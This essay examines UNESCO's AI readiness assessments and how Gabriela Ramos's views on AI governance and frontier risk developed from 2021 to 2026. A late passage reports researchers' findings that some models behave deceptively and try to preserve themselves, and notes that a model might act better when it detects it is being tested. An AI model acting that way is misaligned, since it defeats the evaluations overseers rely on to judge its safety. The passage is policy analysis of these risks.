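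The UN Development Programme (UNDP) runs a separate series of national AI assessments, which are easy to confuse with UNESCO's. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) counts 26 assessments completed between 2024 and 2026 and 10 more under way.

### Does it work?

No independent study seems to have measured the RAM's effects. UNESCO is preparing a synthesis of completed assessments and refining the method, but it has an obvious interest in the result. The states' own reports might have provided further evidence. When they adopted the Recommendation, Azoulay said UNESCO would ask them "to report regularly on their progress and practices", according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. No results from such a reporting round appear to be publicly available.

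UNESCO has introduced the RAM in stages, as money became available, so researchers could compare countries in the first group with similar ones that joined two or three years later and see whether the early group adopted strategies or data protection laws sooner. This would be fairer than just counting new laws in participating countries, because governments that volunteer for an assessment are probably more interested in AI policy than those that don't, and would pass more laws anyway.

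For now, the main evidence is what the assessments found, and some of it is useful. In Senegal, UNESCO reports, farming tools and environmental models trained on data from urban, French-speaking areas worked badly in the countryside and in local languages, a specific problem that a ministry could address. Much of the rest was already available in national statistics. Kenya's assessment found internet access of 17% in rural areas and 44% in urban ones, and Indonesia's found that the country spends 0.2% of GDP on research and development. Officials may still find it helpful to have such figures in one report, next to a list of missing laws.

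The most serious objection is that governments have too much control over the process. Ministries supply many of the answers, sit on the national team and help decide the priorities. A government that uses AI to watch its critics is unlikely to volunteer the details, and the consultant has no power to demand them. If a government ignores the roadmap, UNESCO can't penalise it.

Another weakness is the programme's reliance on outside donors, who provide much of the budget that UNESCO adapts each assessment to fit. Its 2025 submission lists projects covering 15 countries with money from the McGovern Foundation, 24 with money from Japan and 18 with support from the European Commission. If no country appears twice, that makes 57, or roughly four-fifths of the 70. If one donor withdrew, the programme could stop in a whole group of countries. Donors also tend to fund a report, which has a clear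 end date, more readily than the years of legal drafting and staff training that should follow.

The main argument for the RAM is that the alternatives are impractical. A poor country with a handful of officials working on AI couldn't enforce a copy of the EU's AI Act. It needs to know which laws it lacks, which ministry should be in charge and where its data are worst, and a free assessment is a sensible way to find out. Compulsory inspections would be more rigorous, but the governments that fought to add "on a voluntary basis" to the Recommendation would not have agreed to them. Chile's report also shows that a government can invite an assessment and accept some unflattering findings.

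This is a good argument for the RAM as technical help, but a much weaker argument that the RAM holds governments to the Recommendation, since those with the most to hide can decline to take part. UNESCO could improve this cheaply by publishing a list of every assessment and its stage, and returning to each country after two years to record which recommendations the government had carried out.

### UNESCO's AI work in 2026

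In November 2025, Khaled El-Enany of Egypt succeeded Azoulay as Director-General, a post Ramos had also sought. The assessments have continued under him. *Unesco pode exercer papel "moderador" no debate sobre IA, afirma diretor* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reports his view that UNESCO could act as a "moderator" in the debate on AI, a more modest role than setting global rules.

Latin American governments have kept working together on AI ethics. In 2026, twenty countries agreed on a regional plan for ethical AI that includes a new expert group on disinformation, as SciDev.Net reported in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*. Like the Recommendation, the plan will depend on what each government does at home, and Chile's change of direction shows how quickly national policy can shift.

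UNESCO also coordinates the secretariat of the UN's newest forum on AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, jointly with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology. The forum first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with nearly 4,000 people due to attend, and will next meet in New York in 2027. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) count the Recommendation among the foundational texts for the UN's work on AI and human rights, and the RAM and the Ethical Impact Assessment as supplements to it.

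The Dialogue has already moved on to questions that UNESCO's tools don't cover. In the opening session, recorded in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods of evaluating their risks. A government could use the RAM to find out that it has no one qualified to do such evaluations, but the RAM contains no method for doing them. UNESCO's role is to help organise the Dialogue, and governments make the decisions.

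The United States, which rejoined UNESCO in 2023, announced in July 2025 that it would withdraw again at the end of December 2026. Its departure will make it harder for UNESCO to influence frontier AI companies, since many of the leading ones are American and their government will no longer have a seat in the General Conference.

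## What Ramos has said about AI risk, 2021–2026

Ramos has mostly written about harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance, and about the few companies and countries that control the technology. She blames weak governments and commercial competition, and wants public authorities to check AI systems before companies release them. In four articles published between December 2022 and about March 2026, she doesn't discuss human extinction or an AI system escaping human control. She may have discussed these risks in speeches or interviews, so the articles are better evidence of her priorities than of all her views.

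### Bias, surveillance and weak governments, 2021–2022

Ramos had already criticised social scoring and mass surveillance when the Recommendation was new. She made surveillance part of a wider argument about the state in an opinion article written with Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London who studies how governments can steer innovation. Project Syndicate published the article on 26 December 2022, and a New Zealand website reprinted it as *Gabriela Ramos and Mariana Mazzucato call for more robust governance*.

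The article describes harms similar to those in the Recommendation. Ramos and Mazzucato cite an experiment in which robots running a machine-learning algorithm behaved in racist and sexist ways, welfare algorithms that may discriminate against families in real need, and governments that use facial recognition to watch dissidents. They also object to the concentration of power, noting that China and the United States accounted for 80% of private AI investment between 2013 and 2021.

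They trace these problems to light-touch self-regulation and to governments that outsource so much work that they lose the ability to do it themselves. They argue that governments should rebuild that ability and be able to develop sensitive systems without relying on private suppliers, attach conditions to public funding and require large technology companies to be more open. This fills a gap in the Recommendation, because a ministry that buys a housing-benefit algorithm could follow every relevant paragraph and still have no staff who can check the supplier's answers.

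Ramos and Mazzucato's argument about timing applies to far more than welfare algorithms. They write that after the 2008 financial crisis and during the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to come to the rescue after the damage, at great cost. With AI, they warn, even a late rescue might not work. People who worry about frontier risk reason the same way when they call for testing before release, because some damage can't be undone. But Ramos and Mazzucato don't describe a harm too large to repair. They support the point only by noting that AI developers are often surprised by the power of what they build.

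### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. UNESCO responded by promoting the Recommendation. In *Governing GenAI for all and for good*, published later that year in an Indian development journal, Ramos (2023) answered, "We do not need a pause". She argued that governments should instead work harder to make sure they can shape the technology.

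Although they differed on the pause, the two sides wanted much the same regulation. The letter also called for new regulators dedicated to AI, auditing and certification, and liability for harm. Ramos proposed that countries strengthen their data protection authorities or create independent agencies to assess and license AI, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines. She also wanted companies to test AI for safety and trustworthiness before launch, and laws to establish who is liable when it does harm.

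A licence is a stronger measure than anything in the Recommendation, which gives no one the power to block a release over a test result. The FDA can refuse to let a company sell a drug, and an AI regulator on that model could keep a dangerous system off the market. Ramos published the article as her personal view, which may have left her freer to suggest this than in a UNESCO document.

Yet she also wrote that UNESCO's framework "provides the necessary guarantees for cutting-edge foundation and GenAI models". (Foundation models are large models that developers train on vast amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks.) That claim is hard to reconcile with her own proposals, because countries would have less need of a licensing agency if the Recommendation already provided the guarantees. Ramos was in charge of promoting the Recommendation at the time, so her proposals probably reflect her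 views better than her praise for UNESCO's text does.

The letter had asked whether people should let machines flood the media with untruths, automate away all jobs, or risk losing control of civilisation. Ramos discussed the first two at length. She warned that language models can give false information without making this clear, and wanted them to cite real references for their factual claims. She thought the hardest problem with automating jobs was supporting people through a long and painful transition, and noted that companies often rely on poorly treated "ghost workers" in low-income countries to give feedback on their models. She also discussed energy use. Training BLOOM, the least energy-intensive of four models in a Stanford comparison, used as much energy as an average American household does in 41 years.

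Ramos did not address the question about control. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Her article, published that summer or autumn, doesn't mention the statement.

People who say AI can't be regulated commonly argue that if big companies stopped training large models, others would fill the gap. Ramos compares this to claims about chemical and biological weapons, and replies that regulating those weapons has "generally worked". If she is right, governments could enforce a limit on training too, so her objection to a pause must be that it is unnecessary or unwise, rather than impossible.

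The comparison is also an argument for much firmer law than the Recommendation. The treaties against chemical and biological weapons are both binding, but only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty against them.

### The campaign to lead UNESCO, 2024–2025

At the Paris Peace Forum in 2024, Ramos returned to inequality between countries. GZERO Media's *Protecting science from rising populism is critical, says UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos* reports her concern that AI could widen global inequalities because only a few countries develop it.

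Ramos made a similar case in 2025 as a candidate for Director-General of UNESCO. *From code to cooperation* (Ramos, 2025), published in South Africa's Mail & Guardian on 28 June, is evidently by her, since it refers to "My candidacy for director-general". She contrasts a future in which technology helps cure diseases with one in which it deepens inequality, automates discrimination and erodes democratic values. She explains the cause only in general terms, saying that many breakthroughs "outpace our understanding" and that governments and businesses may not be ready to guide them. Her remedy is inclusive governance and strong safeguards, with the G20 and UNESCO helping countries to put them in place.

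The article is campaign material and is vaguer than her 2023 article. Unlike that article, it does not mention licensing or testing before launch, perhaps because a candidate who needs the votes of many governments has little to gain from specifying what they should forbid. Ramos took much the same tone in an interview with Schenker during the campaign, saying "We can and must steer the AI revolution" for the good of humanity. She is fairer than some of her biographers in giving credit, though, and says Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem led the drafting of the Recommendation.

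In the passage most relevant to frontier risk, Ramos welcomes the wider access that open-source models and falling costs have brought, and gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that advanced AI no longer belongs only to Big Tech. This follows from her worry about concentration, because a government that can run a model itself depends less on an American supplier. But anyone who downloads a powerful model can try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. A policy that reduces the power of large companies may therefore make misuse harder to prevent. Ramos doesn't discuss this trade-off in the article, although she mentions in the same passage that AI is speeding up synthetic biology, where the worst misuse might occur.

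She withdrew her candidacy in August 2025. She probably left UNESCO between 23 July 2025, when Oxford Policy Pod's *Shaping the AI we want* (2025) still introduced her as Assistant Director-General, and about March 2026, when her own article described her as a former one.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and Big Tech, 2026

Ramos wrote her most concrete article on AI risk, *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*, after leaving UNESCO. In early 2026, the US defence department designated Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, a "supply-chain risk" after the company insisted on safeguards against using its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued over the designation. Ramos wrote that a private company was apparently showing more concern for ethical limits than the world's most powerful military, and that this meant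 the systems for protecting the public had failed.

Ramos describes more severe harms here than the biased algorithms she discussed in 2022. She now opens her argument with autonomous weapons, which the Recommendation never mentions. She also wants firm bans on mass surveillance, taking people's data without consent, and using AI for profiling and political manipulation.

Ramos blames the competition for investment. The leading American companies compete with each other and with Chinese ones, and governments hesitate to impose rules that might drive them away. Her main evidence is the series of international AI summits. She writes that media coverage of the 2025 summit in Paris focused on the investments France had secured, and that the defining image of the 2026 summit in India was the prime minister surrounded by technology executives. The first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023,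 was mainly about frontier risk, but Ramos describes the summits' original purpose more broadly, as cooperation on governing "transformative technologies".

Her first remedy is public procurement, which accounts for about 13% of GDP in OECD countries. Governments could require safety testing of high-risk systems before deployment and exclude companies that don't meet ethical standards. She thinks legislation should follow. Ramos particularly stresses that AI systems should never have legal personhood, a rule already in the Recommendation, so that a human being or an institution is always responsible. She defends the European Union's AI Act by arguing that drug makers and bridge builders already have to meet safety standards.

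The Anthropic case is an awkward example for this argument because the Pentagon, a public institution, was using its power as a customer against a company that wanted limits. Procurement gives power to the buyer, so a ministry that wants surveillance can use its contracts to get it. Ramos's best answer is her call for legislation, since a law against mass surveillance would bind the ministry as well as its suppliers. But the law would have to pass in a country whose government may not want it, and courts would have to be willing to enforce it.

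She ends by warning that countries without such institutions "risk losing control over how new technologies are used". In context, she is referring to governments losing influence over companies and other states, not to AI systems escaping human control.

On 12 November 2026, The Business Times, a Singapore newspaper, published another article by Ramos, under a headline saying that Big Tech shouldn't decide unilaterally which AI risks the public will bear. The caption to its photograph of Elon Musk says that the largest technology companies don't pay their fair share of tax. The headline could apply to a catastrophic accident as easily as to job losses, so it isn't good evidence that she has changed her mind about frontier risk. But it fits the question "Who should be in charge?", which she and Mazzucato asked in 2022.

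Ramos is now a research affiliate at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and a senior fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Both organizations work on the governance of advanced AI, but neither post shows what she thinks about extinction or loss of control. Since 2024 she has co-chaired a task force that wants companies to disclose their effects on inequality. That work is closer to the subject of her articles.

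### Her position on frontier risk

Ramos's clearest statement on the most capable models is in the 2023 article, where she writes that their rapid adoption and growing abilities "deepen the known risks of AI" and lengthen the list of unknowns. She seems to see these models as a stronger reason for the public oversight she already wanted, not as a separate problem that needs its own rules. She doesn't rank frontier risk against present harms in any of the four articles, or call it a distraction from them as some critics of the pause letter did in 2023.

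This position has changed little, but the remedies she proposes have become firmer. In 2023, she presented the Recommendation as sufficient for the newest models while also arguing for licences. By 2026, she put much more weight on legislation. She listed voluntary principles among the approaches that governments had tried while commercial pressure kept pushing them into "a race to the bottom". Events may have persuaded her, or she may have been able to write more freely once she no longer had to promote UNESCO's text.

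### Do rules for present harms prepare for frontier risk?

If Ramos is right to treat the most capable models as part of a general problem, a country that builds a good regulator for today's harms will also be better prepared for worse ones. There are good reasons to think so. A regulator needs legal powers to demand documents and stop a release, staff who understand the technology, and courts that will uphold its decisions. These take years to create, so a government that began only after a serious accident would be much too late. Chile's new data protection law, for example, was not due to take effect until December 2026, about three years after UNESCO's assessment recommended the reform.

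The argument is weaker for the tests themselves, because a team that is excellent at checking the housing-benefit algorithm may be unable to test whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon. A ministry can check the algorithm by running it on old claims, comparing its decisions with the correct ones and counting the errors for each group of claimants. Testing the model requires specialists in biology, secure facilities and a way to judge answers that nobody should try out.

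A California State Assembly analysis from July 2025 or earlier makes a similar distinction. It contrasts the "concrete, common risks" of automated decisions with those of frontier models, which it calls speculative and remote for now but possibly catastrophic. Models have become much more capable since then. The analysis also notes that some safety researchers had found deceptive and self-preserving behaviour in models. This is a serious problem for Ramos's plan to test AI like any other product, because a model, unlike a bridge, might behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. A regulator would need ways to detect this, and would have reason to distrust a good result.

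Ramos wants products tested before they reach the market or a government deploys them. That is early enough for a benefits algorithm, which can't refuse anyone's claim until a ministry uses it. A frontier model could do harm earlier, if someone stole it or if it acted against its developer's wishes during internal use. Preventing this would require checks during development and rules on security. It would also require thresholds, set in advance, at which the developer must take extra precautions or stop. Neither the Recommendation nor Ramos's four articles include them.

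The best reply on her behalf is that specialist testing achieves little without the authority she wants to create. If a testing institute finds that a model is dangerous and the developer can release it anyway, the institute has only given advice. A licensing agency could refuse to license the model based on the same finding. It could also have a separate division for frontier models, with its own experts and thresholds, just as a medicines regulator tests vaccines differently from hip implants. Voters are also more likely to support such an agency if it already protects them from unfair decisions about jobs and benefits. On this view, Ramos has the right institution in mind but would have to expand its role considerably.

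Ramos points out that control over access to their markets gives governments real influence over how companies deploy AI products. That holds for a chatbot or a hiring tool, but a small country that refused to license a frontier model would still have no protection if someone abroad used the model to create a disease or launch a cyberattack. Regulators in most countries can't solve this problem, because their countries' safety depends on tests and limits in the few countries where companies develop these models, and on whether those few share what they find.
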